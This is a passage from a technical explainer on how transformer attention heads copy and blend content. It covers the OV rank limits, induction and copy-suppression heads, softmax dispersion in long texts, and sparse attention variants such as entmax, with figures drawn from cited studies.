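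It is unclear how far token erasure extends beyond the two Llama models, and results differed even between those two. Feucht and colleagues used the drop in probe accuracy to find sequences that each model might treat as units. In Wikipedia text, about 45% of the sequences found for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8b. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, and many of its sequences were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists".

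### Why overwriting isn't moving

Overwriting can look like moving if a later token copies content from the last token of "northeastern" and the original position loses that content a few layers afterwards. The original position would have lost it even without the copy, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions.

Training could still coordinate copying with deletion. If later positions usually read some content by layer 10, a model loses little by deleting it at layer 11. In most texts, this would be hard to tell apart from a move, but the model would also delete the content in texts where no later position reads it. The head that relocates the content about Alice removes it from some directions in the stream as it writes it into others. This is closer to a literal move, but the content stays at the same position.

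Oskin's artificial vectors also faded at the positions where he added them while affecting other positions. When he added them at layer 0, the typical change at positions he hadn't altered was 0.40 times the change at those he had. When he added them at layer 11, the ratio was 0.04. The vectors that spread most to other positions also faded most at their own, because an early vector passes through more layers where heads can copy it and other vectors can cover it.

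## What form the copied content takes

Even in *one-hot attention*, the limiting case in which one source has all the weight, W_V discards most of the directions in the source's residual stream, and W_O writes the rest into directions that may be quite different from the original ones.

### What fits through a head

The *rank* of a linear map is the number of independent directions its output can have. A head's OV map first converts the stream into a value vector, so its rank can't exceed the length of that vector, as Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) point out in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. In Llama-2-7b, the stream has 4,096 numbers and a value vector has 128, so the head's output lies in a subspace with at most 128 dimensions, about 3% of the stream, whatever the source holds. The source could change in at least 3,968 independent directions without changing its value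 vector.

The head in the toy example preserved a token's full identity, because the identity took only three numbers and the value vector had three. Suppose instead that the value vector has one number, which W_V computes by adding the first two numbers of the stream. This number is 1 for both Alice and Bob, and 0 for "to". If the head puts all its attention on Alice, it passes on the information that the source is a name, but not which name.

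A head that passes on only 3% as many numbers as the residual stream holds can still convey a token's identity in full, while dropping nearly everything else at that position. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams, token embeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, and 128 numbers are more than enough to tell tens of thousands of tokens apart. Llama-2-7b also has 32 heads per layer, each passing on 128 numbers, so a whole layer reading one source could in principle pass on the entire 4,096-number vector.

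W_O determines where the content goes. If two heads write into separate subspaces, their copies can share a stream without interfering. The derivation in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, which ended with eight vectors in one stream, shows how. Write e for a token's embedding, p for the vector that encodes its place, and V₁ and V₂ for the OV maps of the two heads. Position i holds token a. The first head there reads token b at position j. The second reads token a′ at position i′, where the first head has already read token b′ at position j′. The stream at i is then:

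(e_a + p_i) + V₁(e_b + p_j) + V₂(e_a′ + p_i′) + V₂V₁(e_b′ + p_j′)

These are the eight vectors, in four pairs of a token and its place.

The last pair is a copy of a copy, transformed by two OV maps in turn. Elhage and colleagues call two heads combined this way a *virtual attention head*, because the combination has its own table of attention weights and its own OV map, V₂V₁. The second head can't recover what the first dropped, because the rank of a product is never higher than that of either factor. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model they analysed, but speculate that these heads matter more in larger models.

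Keeping every copy in its own subspace takes a lot of room. The derivation ignores the rank limit by assuming that each OV map preserves its input perfectly, which the paper calls the main simplification of its analysis. Its small test model has two layers with one head each and allots 32 numbers to a token and its place, so its four subspaces need 4 × 32 = 128 numbers per position. Each further layer multiplies the number of subspaces by one plus the number of heads. A model with the shape of GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) would need 13¹², or about 23 trillion, subspaces, but its residual stream has only 768 numbers per position. Heads in real models must therefore drop content, write into overlapping directions, or both.

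### Testing whether a head copies

A broad definition of copying covers all of this, including the head that passes on only "this is a name". Researchers often want to know only whether reading a token makes the model more likely to output that same token. Elhage and colleagues devised a test for this that needs only the model's weights. They applied it to a one-layer model without MLPs, where a head's output goes straight to the prediction.

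1. **Multiply the matrices from input to output.** Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into embeddings and W_U the one that turns the final stream into *logits*, the scores of all possible next tokens before the last softmax. The product M = W_U W_O W_V W_E has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each column lists how much the head raises or lowers every logit when it gives that source token all its attention. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries.
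2. **Find the eigenvalues.** An eigenvector of M is a vector v that M only stretches or flips, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted combination of tokens. The rank limit makes the calculation manageable, because M has no more non-zero eigenvalues than a value vector has numbers, and the small matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O has the same ones.
3. **Look at the signs.** If λ is positive, reading the combination v raises the logits of that same combination. Most eigenvectors have positive and negative entries, so v typically sets two groups of tokens against each other, such as singular and plural words. Each group raises its own members and lowers those of the other.
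4. **Compare with chance.** A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many that are complex numbers. A clear majority of positive ones suggests copying.

By this test, 10 of the model's 12 heads were copying to a significant degree, which matched the researchers' inspection of the largest entries of M. Some of that copying was indirect. At the fragment "R", some heads read an earlier single-token "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Other entries weren't copying. When a head at "K" reads "Israel", for instance, it raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

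The entries also show a mistake caused by using the same OV map at every destination. A head that reads "keep" can help the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But its effect on the output depends only on "keep", so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, since a matrix can have only positive ones and still make some tokens lower their own logits. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

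| | Head reads "Alice" | Head reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of "Alice" | +4 | +3 |
| Change in the logit of "Bob" | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 2 and 1, with eigenvectors (3, −2) and (1, −1). Both eigenvalues are positive, yet reading "Bob" makes "Bob" less likely, which is possible because the two eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries (here 2 + 1 = 4 − 1). If the eigenvalues are all positive, tokens therefore raise their own logits on average, though an individual token may still lower its own.

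Other tests use the diagonal directly, or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. In the one-layer model, these tests mostly agreed with the eigenvalues. The copying scores for name mover heads, a well-known group in GPT-2 small, are similar.

All of these tests follow content from the embedding to the output logits, so they can miss a head that copies a token faithfully into a subspace that only later heads read.

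### Copy suppression

A head can also copy with the sign reversed. In the toy example, an OV map that turned Alice's (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0; −1, 0, 0) would pass on her identity just as precisely. But if the last three numbers serve as logits, this copy makes "Alice" less likely.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head of this kind, L10H7 in GPT-2 small (head 7 of layer 10, counting from 0). When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, L10H7 attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers raise the logit for "love", because repeating a recent word is often a good guess. L10H7 attends to "love" and lowers that logit, which leaves more probability for "war". By the paper's measure, this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

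L10H7 is still a copying head in the broad sense, because what it writes depends on which token it reads and the source keeps its content. A test based only on raised logits would class it as the opposite of a copying head.

### Induction heads

The best-known copying heads work in pairs across two layers. An *induction head* continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Alice Bob" appears and "Alice" comes up again later, the head makes "Bob" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads do this in small models without MLPs.

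1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* at "Bob" reads "Alice" and writes a copy into the stream at "Bob". That stream now holds its own token and a record of the token before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Alice" computes its query from its own token. At "Bob", it computes the key from the copy of "Alice". The two match, so "Bob" gets a high score.
3. The induction head's OV map takes Bob's own token from that stream and writes it in a form that raises the logit of "Bob".

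The two copies have different forms. The copy of "Alice" only helps the induction head find the right position, while the copy of "Bob" reaches the prediction. The induction head reads both tokens from the stream at "Bob" but has to pass on only "Bob", so it helps that an OV map drops most of what it reads.

To check this account, the researchers looked at the eigenvalues of M and of the matrix that matches queries with keys in each head. The eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly positive for all the induction heads. The researchers had picked these heads partly because their keys depend heavily on a first-layer head, but they concluded that this didn't make the check circular, since a strong dependence could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help.

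In the two-layer model in *Invariant Learning Dynamics*, copied content has to arrive in a form that the output layer can read. The paper describes the model's induction circuit with three learned quantities: one for attending to the previous token, one for matching, and one that lets the output layer read from the subspace into which the second head writes. With only these three left in place, the model scored 75% on a task that requires an induction head, compared with 77% for the intact model. When the third was removed and the first two were kept, the model scored zero because the output layer could no longer read what the second head had written.

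This kind of weight analysis is much harder in larger models, so in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. They also proposed that in large models the same heads copy more loosely, finding something similar to the current word and copying something similar to what followed it. If the similar words were translations of each other, the head could help translate a sentence word by word. They found heads in larger models that appeared to copy this way, but couldn't show the mechanism.

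### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Token-by-token copying is hard to use for translation. French "pommes de terre" and English "potatoes" can split into different numbers of tokens, so there may be no single token to copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that models handle this with *concept induction heads*, which copy a representation of a whole word or name, in addition to the *token induction heads* that copy one token at a time.

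The researchers used activation patching to look for both kinds in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt began with random tokens followed by a multi-token name or word, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens then appeared again, followed by "w". In a second version of the prompt, different random tokens replaced the whole first half, so there was nothing to copy.

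For each head, they took the output at the token just before the second "w" in the first version and patched it into the second version. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" one position later. A head that copies only the next token would provide "w". If a head's output also raises the probability of "ax", it probably carries information about the whole word. To score token copying, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the next token.

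The two scores picked out mostly different heads. As a control, Feucht and colleagues checked whether any head helped with the second of several random tokens. Some did, but the largest effect was at most a third as large as with real names, so these heads weren't simply copying several tokens at once.

Token heads and concept heads also read different positions. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), token heads mostly attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". The work on token erasure suggested that models store a representation of the whole word at its last token. In this model, a head's token score correlated with its attention to the next token (r = 0.63), and its concept score with its attention to the last token of the word (r = 0.44).

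To find out what each kind of head does, the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated text. The model had to continue a list of ten words with a second list of their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or of the same words again.

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
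| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Either set of heads can copy English words, so the model still copies them under either treatment. These results are for Llama-2-7b. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

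With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it had been copying exactly. It turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and left out a phrase elsewhere in the sentence. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a one-line equivalent. The paper compares this to deep dyslexia, a condition caused by brain injury. One patient with the condition read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

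The clearest evidence about the form of the copied content comes from a patching experiment with translation prompts. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b one prompt to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and another to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they patched the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model tended to output the Chinese word for "child", so these heads had passed on the word's meaning without its language. Patching the outputs of *function vector heads*, which help to specify the task, instead changed the output language while preserving the meaning.

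This complicates the proposal by Olsson and colleagues that the same heads copy both literally and loosely. In these models, different heads mostly do the two kinds of copying, and the models can still translate without the heads that copy literally. But the division isn't complete. The head with the third-highest token score in Llama-2-7b also attends to "ane", and some concept heads in OLMo-2-7b scored high on token copying earlier in training. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word.

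The OV maps themselves support the distinction. In the vector arithmetic study, Feucht and colleagues summed the OV maps of the top 80 concept heads and applied the result to the residual stream at the last token of various words. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed streams. For changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding", the OV maps of token heads worked better. Accuracy held up when the researchers cut the summed map of the 80 heads to its 256 strongest dimensions out of 4,096. This suggests that the improvement came from selecting a subspace, which the first result left uncertain because the summed map has full rank.

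### Copying spread over several heads

Feucht and colleagues had to disable or patch dozens of heads at a time to get their clearest results, so a single head may not be the right unit to study. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues examined this question in an 18-layer model in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic's interpretability team. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

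Their main tool, a *multi-token transcoder*, is a set of 100,000 features trained to substitute for one attention layer. Each feature responds to one kind of content at the source and writes one fixed vector at the destination. It uses its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention weights to determine how much each source counts for each destination. A version in which each feature could use only one head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret.

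The restricted version is a special case of the other, so some loss was inevitable. The size of the loss is better evidence, and Jermyn and colleagues call it a moderate reason to believe that models spread single features over several heads. A related experiment on value vectors suggested that features also span layers. If so, a test of one head's OV map, such as the eigenvalue test, may capture only part of what the model copies.

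In the update, the researchers also looked for a division between narrow and broad copying. A rule such as "after *keep … in*, predict *mind*" needs to pass on only one dimension of content, while an induction head has to pass on many. Each transcoder feature carries one dimension, so broad copying should appear as a large cluster of features that use the same combination of heads. The researchers expected many small clusters and a few large ones, but cluster sizes followed a smooth power law with no gap between small and large. The value vectors showed a similar pattern. Heads that pass on a token's full identity and heads that pass on a single property may therefore be two ends of a continuum.

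The results suggest that in trained models, what a head copies is linked to where it copies from. A head computes the two separately, but features trained on both together were somewhat cleaner than features that the researchers first found in the stream and then passed through the heads. Jermyn and colleagues consider the link likely, though one of their two comparisons supported it only weakly.

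## When attention selects one source and when it spreads

A head copies from a single source only if softmax gives that source nearly all the weight. That weight depends on how far the source's score is above the other scores and on how many other sources there are.

### How large a gap one source needs

Suppose a destination can read n sources. One has a score of s, and each of the other n − 1 has a score of s − g. The difference g is the *logit gap*. Softmax then gives the top source a weight of

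e^s / (e^s + (n − 1)e^(s − g)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g))

With a gap of 2, the top source gets 79% of the weight if there are three sources, but only 0.18% if there are 4,000. Each competitor still gets far less than the top source, but together they get almost everything. The gap has to be much larger before one source dominates a text of 4,000 tokens:

| Logit gap | Weight of the top source among 4,000 |
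|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025% |
| 5.69 | 7% |
| 8.29 | 50% |
| 10.5 | 90% |
| 12.9 | 99% |
| 14.78 | 99.8% |

Solving the formula for the gap shows how this requirement grows with the length of the text. To give the top source a weight of w, a head needs

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

Each doubling of n therefore adds only about ln 2, or 0.69, to the required gap. A weight of 90% requires a gap of 10.5 among 4,000 sources and 16.0 among a million.

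Real competitors don't all have the same score, but the formula still gives limits on the top source's weight. Setting g to the gap between the top source and the runner-up gives the lower limit, because no other competitor scores higher than the runner-up. Setting g to the *spread*, the distance from the top score to the lowest, gives the upper limit. In the toy example, the scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, so the gap is 1.26 and the spread is 1.95. The limits are 64% and 78%, and Alice's actual weight is 70%.

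### Why weights shrink in long texts

A head could keep a source's weight constant as the text grows by widening the gap between that source's score and the others, but only up to a limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove a short lemma about this limit in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. The lemma involves the *temperature* θ, a number by which softmax divides every score before exponentiating. Ordinary attention has a temperature of 1, and lower temperatures concentrate the weight on the highest scores.

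**Lemma.** Suppose all n scores lie between fixed numbers a and b, and the temperature θ > 0 is fixed. Then every weight lies between e^(−(b − a)/θ) / n and e^((b − a)/θ) / n.

**Proof.** The numerator of any weight is at most e^(b/θ). The denominator is a sum of n terms, each at least e^(a/θ), so it is at least n e^(a/θ). Dividing the first bound by the second gives the upper limit. Swapping a and b gives the lower limit.

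Neither exponential depends on n, so every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of sources grows. Veličković and colleagues call this *dispersion*.

They then show that the scores in a transformer do stay within fixed limits, under four assumptions: the vocabulary is finite, every operation in the network is continuous, the temperature is above 0, and the head can read the whole text. A finite vocabulary means only finitely many different vectors can enter the first layer. A continuous operation such as an MLP keeps its outputs within fixed limits if its inputs are. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and an average can't go outside the range of what it averages, however many items there are. So the queries and keys in every layer stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text, and so do their dot products.

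The conclusion doesn't apply to a head with a sliding window, because the window caps n, or to a model whose position encodings contain numbers that grow with the text's length. The lemma also limits only the weights of individual sources. If a tenth of the tokens in any text score highly, together they can keep most of the weight at any length.

The lemma also doesn't specify how long a text must be before dispersion matters. With a spread of 5, no source can have more than half the weight once there are about 150 sources, but with a spread of 14.78 this limit takes about 2.6 million sources to reach.

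Veličković and colleagues studied dispersion by training a small model with a single attention head. The model receives a set of items and must report a property of the item with the largest value. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items and tested it on much larger ones, averaging the results over ten training runs. The table's last column gives the results for a modified softmax that lowers the temperature when attention is spread out.

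| Items in the set | Accuracy | Accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The head attended cleanly to the largest item in sets of the training size, but its attention became more evenly spread in larger sets. Under the gap formula, a head needs a gap of 7.3 to give one item 99% of the weight among 16 items, and the same gap gives that item only 8% among 16,384.

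Dispersion probably isn't the only reason accuracy falls, because larger sets also make the task harder. If the values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the largest exceeds the second largest by an average of 1/17 in a set of 16, but by only 1/16,385 in a set of 16,384. The head must then distinguish two nearly identical items, and it sometimes gives the wrong one the top score. A lower temperature can't fix that error, which may be why the adaptive version helped so little.

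### Score spreads in trained models

Veličković and colleagues also measured spreads in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, as they processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across all heads, the spreads in Gemma 2B ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 and averaged 5.69. In Gemma 7B, they ranged from 0.09 to 32.74 and averaged 5.82.

With 4,000 sources, a single source can have a weight of at most 7% if the spread is 5.69, and at most 8% if it is 5.82. So a head with an average spread must have been blending sources for a destination near the end of that file. The most extreme heads could have put almost all their weight on one source.

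But the spread sets only an upper limit on sharpness, which a head reaches only if all the other sources tie for the lowest score. If 4,000 scores were spaced evenly over a range of 14.78, the top source would get about 0.4% of the weight, instead of the 99.8% it would get if the others tied. A single very low score can make the spread large, however close the top scores are to each other.

The limit also depends heavily on the destination's position, because a destination near the start of the file has few sources to read. With 100 sources, a spread of 5.69 allows a weight of up to 75%, and with 16 sources it allows up to 95%. A head that can come close to copying in a short prompt may therefore be unable to in a long one.

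Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why models don't learn larger spreads. Errors in the training data may keep the parameters from growing without limit. Once a head is already sharp on the training texts, lowering the other scores further barely changes the output, so training does little to lower them. They also prove that a large spread requires large query and key matrices or long input vectors, and normalisation usually keeps the input vectors short.

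### Hard attention

Theorists who study what transformers can compute often replace softmax with *hard attention*, in which only the top-scoring source or sources get any weight. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of recipes for setting a transformer's weights by hand, distinguishes two main versions:

- **Unique-hard attention** puts all the weight on one source. If several sources tie for the top score, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost.
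- **Average-hard attention**, also called saturated attention, divides the weight equally among all the sources that tie for the top score.

For scores of 2, 2 and 0, leftmost unique-hard attention gives weights of (1, 0, 0), average-hard attention gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and softmax gives (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). Unique-hard attention is always one-hot, so the head copies. Average-hard attention copies if one source has the highest score and blends if sources tie for it.

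*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that softmax turns into average-hard attention as the temperature approaches 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores above become 20, 20 and 0, and the third source's weight falls to about a billionth. Some theorists have argued that average-hard attention is a realistic approximation to trained transformers, but at a fixed temperature the approximation is good only if the gaps between the highest score and the lower ones are large.

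In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) work out when softmax can replace hard attention at any text length without changing the model's parameters. They start from an obstacle Hahn proved in 2020. In a softmax transformer with fixed parameters, bounded position encodings and sufficiently smooth operations, changing one token changes any output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the text length. With average-hard attention, the change can stay the same size at every length.

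Yang and colleagues get around this obstacle in two ways, one of which is to lower the temperature as the text gets longer. They prove that softmax can approximate any average-hard transformer if the temperature is somewhat lower than the gap between the top score and the rest. In many published constructions, this gap shrinks as the text grows, so the temperature must fall with it.

The other way is to use position encodings that grow with the text. Suppose a head has to read the source at position t, and its score for the source at position j is γ(2tj − j²). This equals γt² − γ(j − t)², so the score is a parabola that peaks at t. The two neighbours of t score γ lower, and the next two score 4γ lower. Distant sources add almost nothing to the total, so extra text hardly affects the weight at t. With γ = 3, that weight stays at about 91% however long the text is.

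This doesn't contradict the dispersion lemma, because the scores have no fixed limits. A source 1,000 positions away from t scores 3 million lower. If the copied value is known to be either 0 or 1, an MLP can then remove the remaining error by rounding. It can't round an arbitrary vector this way, so the construction doesn't recover an exact copy from a blend of arbitrary contents.

### Finding a position and finding a symbol

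With some ways of finding a source, the gap in scores shrinks as the text grows. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes several methods of looking up a position. One gives every position its own dimension, which keeps the gap at 1 but needs a vector with as many dimensions as the longest text has positions. Another encodes each position as a direction in a small space, which takes only a few numbers, but the directions of neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart as the text grows. The score for position 100 exceeds the score for position 101 by only about 0.00000002. Hard attention can use a gap that small, but for softmax the gap would first have to be multiplied by about a hundred million.

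Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, found a similar problem with rotary position encoding, which many current models use. This encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The researchers compared *positional* heads, which attend a certain number of places back whatever symbol is there, with *symbolic* heads, which attend to a certain symbol wherever it is.

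In the constructed heads, each score is the cosine of the angle between a query and a key. A positional head has to align its query with the key at the right position. All n positions share one circle, so another key lies within an angle of about 2π/n of the right one. The gap between the right key's score and the next highest therefore can't exceed 2π²/n². A symbolic head has to separate only the symbols, and eight letters can be 45 degrees apart. The rotation reduces this separation slowly. With angles taken from trained models, the gap at 100 tokens is at most 0.002 for the positional head and 0.13 for the symbolic one.

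The researchers tested the prediction on two tasks. In one, a number specifies how many places the model should go back, and in the other, a letter specifies which letter it should find. They trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer on each task. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90% on texts 53 times as long as those in training. On the number task, the model barely generalized to longer texts.

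GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the same difference on simplified versions of the tasks, with reasoning off. At a length of 100, all three scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. But this is weak evidence about attention, because the researchers couldn't inspect the models' heads, and a language model may be bad at counting places for other reasons. The constructed heads also use a single rotation speed, while real heads combine many.

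### Sharpness varies from head to head

In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharp individual heads are in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using the *entropy* of each destination's attention weights A, −Σ A ln A. Entropy is 0 when one source gets all the weight and ln n when n sources share it equally.

They describe two kinds of head. In *rigid* heads, entropy stays below 0.00001 throughout the text, which means that less than a millionth of the weight goes to anything but the top source. In *dynamic* heads, entropy rises and falls over the text. The same head can be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so a head that copies from a single source on test prompts may blend several sources on other texts.

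Rigid heads may be less common than this suggests, because of how Xu and colleagues measured entropy across inputs. To save computation, they divided the text into segments, summarized each one by the largest and smallest value of each coordinate in its queries and keys, and computed attention between the summaries. These summaries can match each other much more strongly than any actual query and key do. The published pseudocode also omits the usual division of the scores by √d. If the program omits it too, every gap between scores is about 11 times too large. For comparison, an entropy of 0.00001 over 4,000 individual tokens needs a gap of about 23 if all the other tokens score equally, which is more than the largest spread in Gemma 2B.

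Even a truly rigid head may not be copying anything useful. Many heads put most of their weight on an *attention sink*, a position, such as the first token, that contributes little content.

Still, heads differ enough for engineers to make use of the difference. Xu and colleagues used their measure to decide how much of the prompt each head should read, with a small fixed amount for rigid heads and a variable amount for dynamic ones. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, switching from full attention to this method lowered Llama's average score from 48.94 to 48.91 and Qwen's from 48.82 to 47.98. So most of the sources that the method skipped contributed little to the models' answers, even though softmax gives each of them some weight.

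### Designs that change the blend

Some designs replace or adjust softmax to make attention sharper. The toy example, with scores of 1.95 for Alice, 0.69 for Bob and 0 for "to", shows what each does to the weights:

| Method | Alice | Bob | "to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Softmax at temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Top-2 selection, then softmax | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
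| Entmax with α = 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Entmax with α = 2 (sparsemax) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower temperature multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, but no weight reaches exactly 0. A fixed temperature only delays dispersion, while one that falls as the text gets longer can prevent it. For example, if a head multiplies its scores by ln n, the weight of a top source with an original gap of g becomes 1 / (1 + (n − 1)n^(−g)). In long texts, this approaches 1 if g is above 1 and 0 if g is below 1. Yang and colleagues cite two experiments in which this kind of scaling helped models handle longer texts.

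Setting the temperature of a trained model to 0 is riskier. The head then copies only the source with the top score, and if that source is wrong, it loses the information a blend would have kept from the right one. For this reason, Veličković and colleagues' adaptive method chooses a temperature from the entropy of the weights and never raises it above 1. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with this method on 30 algorithmic tasks, accuracy improved on nearly all of them. Adding it to an already trained Gemma didn't work well. The numbers in these tasks often span several tokens, so attending to only one token loses part of the number.

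A head can also use top-k selection, which keeps only the k highest-scoring sources and applies softmax to those. If the top source scores 5.69 above each of the others, cutting 4,000 sources to 64 raises its weight from 7% to 82%. The head still blends the sources it keeps, so top-k selection produces a copy only when k is 1. If all 64 sources have the same score, each gets a weight of 1/64.

Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, found that top-k selection can also speed up training. On eight tasks with structured inputs, models with top-k attention often learned considerably faster than models with full attention and did at least as well on new examples. Fixed patterns, such as reading only nearby tokens, did not have this benefit. Ram and colleagues explain that selecting the top scores narrows the range of scores that softmax receives,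 which makes its output less sensitive to small changes. With full attention, a head needs a wide range of scores to concentrate its weight on one source. To give that source 90% of the weight, the head must score it 10.5 above the others when there are 4,000 sources, but only 4.9 above them when there are 16.

**Entmax.** This family of functions can give sources a weight of exactly 0 without fixing their number in advance. The weight of a source with score s is

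[(α − 1)s − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

where []₊ replaces negative numbers with 0, and the function chooses τ so that the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1, entmax turns into softmax. For larger α, attention becomes exactly one-hot once the gap reaches 1/(α − 1), which is 2 for α = 1.5 and 1 for α = 2. This threshold doesn't depend on n. So entmax can copy from one source in a text of any length with a gap that softmax would find far too small. If the top scores are close together, it still blends.

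Computing entmax over every token takes a lot of computation, so Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, use it only to choose blocks of text, and then apply softmax to the tokens inside those blocks. Earlier designs average the softmax weights of several heads and then choose a fixed number of blocks. Huang and colleagues prove that dispersion returns in this averaging step, which can make the choice of blocks noisy. DashAttention avoids dispersion if the number of blocks with non-zero weight grows more slowly than the text. Entmax encourages this slower growth but doesn't guarantee it.

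The researchers adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to each design and tested it on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks, with texts of 16,000 tokens. DashAttention skipped about three quarters of the text and scored 83.6%, compared with 85.3% for full attention. Two designs that choose a fixed number of blocks scored 78.9% and 55.0%. The model scored 86.7% when they trained it with DashAttention but ran it with full attention. It had apparently learned scores that also work well with softmax, so the benefit didn't come only from skipping text when the model runs.

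In **differential attention**, a head computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts a multiple λ of the second from the first. If the first set is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the second is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and λ is 0.5, the result is (0.55, 0, −0.05). Bob's weight cancels to zero, and the head writes a small negative multiple of "to". The weights no longer sum to 1, and some can be negative, so the output isn't an average of the sources. Veličković and colleagues doubt that this prevents dispersion, since both sets of weights may already have dispersed before the subtraction. The dispersion lemma supports their doubt, because if every weight in both sets shrinks like 1/n, so does every difference.

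In *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) keep the subtraction but drop softmax. Each of their two sets of weights includes only the scores above a threshold, which rises slowly with text length because a longer text contains more sources that match by chance. Assuming that chance matches behave like random noise, they prove that the expected number of these matches above the threshold stays constant as the text grows. They report that more than 99% of the weights are exactly 0, though in a nine-word test sentence the share fell to about half in the middle layers. A head can also give every source a weight of 0 and so write nothing, which is impossible with softmax.

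## What the destination can recover from a mixture

When a head blends Alice and Bob, it writes a share of each rather than a third name. In the toy example, the value vectors of the three tokens are at right angles, so weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) put (0.5, 0.5, 0) into the last three places of the stream at "to". A later head can recover Alice's share by reading the first of those numbers and Bob's by reading the second.

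In a real model, the vectors for different sources are rarely at exact right angles, and how much a later layer can recover depends on the angles between them. Suppose a head writes in only two dimensions and would write (1, 0) if Alice had all the weight. It gives a weight of 0.7 to Alice, 0.2 to Bob, and the remaining 0.1 to a token whose value vector is zero.

| Bob's vector | Mixture | What a later layer can recover |
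|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), at right angles to Alice's | (0.7, 0.2) | Both shares, from one number each |
| (0.6, 0.8), at 53 degrees | (0.82, 0.16) | Both shares, after a correction |
| (1, 0), parallel | (0.9, 0) | Only the sum of the shares |
| (−1, 0), opposed | (0.5, 0) | Only the difference |

At 53 degrees, the first number is 0.82 instead of 0.7 because 0.12 of it comes from Bob. A later layer can correct this by taking the dot product of the mixture with (1, −0.75), which gives exactly 0.7. The correction gets harder as the angle between the two vectors shrinks. At 10 degrees, the correcting vector must be 5.8 times as long as Alice's, so it can also magnify unrelated content by that factor. If the vectors are parallel, no later computation can separate them.

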